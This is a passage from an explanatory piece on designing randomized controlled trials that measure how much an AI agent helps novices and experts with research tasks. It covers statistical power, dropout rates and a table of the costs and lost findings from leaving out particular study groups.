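*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter threshold for new claims about AI. To the three kinds of validity above, it adds statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are strong enough to support the conclusion. It also cites evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half in replications. If the gain is 10 points instead of the hoped-for 20, a cell of 60 is less than a third of the size needed.

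Participants also drop out. In Boston, 25 of 153 stopped early or missed too many sessions. If the same share left this trial and counted as failures, the two success rates would fall to about 8% and 25%, and each cell would need about 75 people. The Boston team greatly overestimated completion rates, so researchers should first run a small pilot to check that some people succeed and some fail.

### Which groups to leave out

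Each cell costs $120,000 in pay at $50 an hour, and few teams could recruit 180 published ecologists. Every saving leaves a question open.

| Group left out | People saved | Pay saved | What nobody could then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the chat model | 180 | $360,000 | Whether an agent adds anything to advice |
| All first-year students | 180 | $360,000 | Whether assisted novices match beginning researchers |
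| Experts with the agent | 60 | $120,000 | Whether novices or experts gain more |
| Experts with the internet | 60 | $120,000 | How much of the gap to unassisted experts closes |
| Agent alone | 0 | $0 | Whether people improve or spoil the agent's work |
| Novices with the internet | 60 | $120,000 | How much the agent added |

The chat groups are the easiest to drop, because with 60 people per cell the trial would usually miss a 10-point difference between chat and agent. Dropping the students as well leaves four cells, with 240 people and $480,000 in pay. The agent's solo runs cost so little that there is no good reason to drop them.

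A study that leaves out the unassisted novices and assumes they would all fail can overstate uplift. More than half of the Boston internet group learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. If 15% of novices could do the skylark analysis with a search engine and two weeks of effort, a 30% success rate with the agent would be an uplift of 15 points, rather than the 30 points implied by assuming they would all fail.

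If the question is whether an agent lets non-experts do expert-level work, the money is better spent on three larger groups: novices with the internet, novices with the agent, and experts with the internet. With 100 people in each group, the comparison between the two novice groups meets the stricter threshold. Pay totals $600,000, or $1 million if the experts receive $150 an hour. If a newer model appears before the trial ends, the team should keep the old one running for people already enrolled and recruit another group of novices to use the new one. It should also recruit a few more novices who use only the internet, to check that the later recruits are similar to the earlier ones. Adding 100 novices with the new model would increase pay by $200,000. The trial would still not show whether experts gain more from the agent than novices do.
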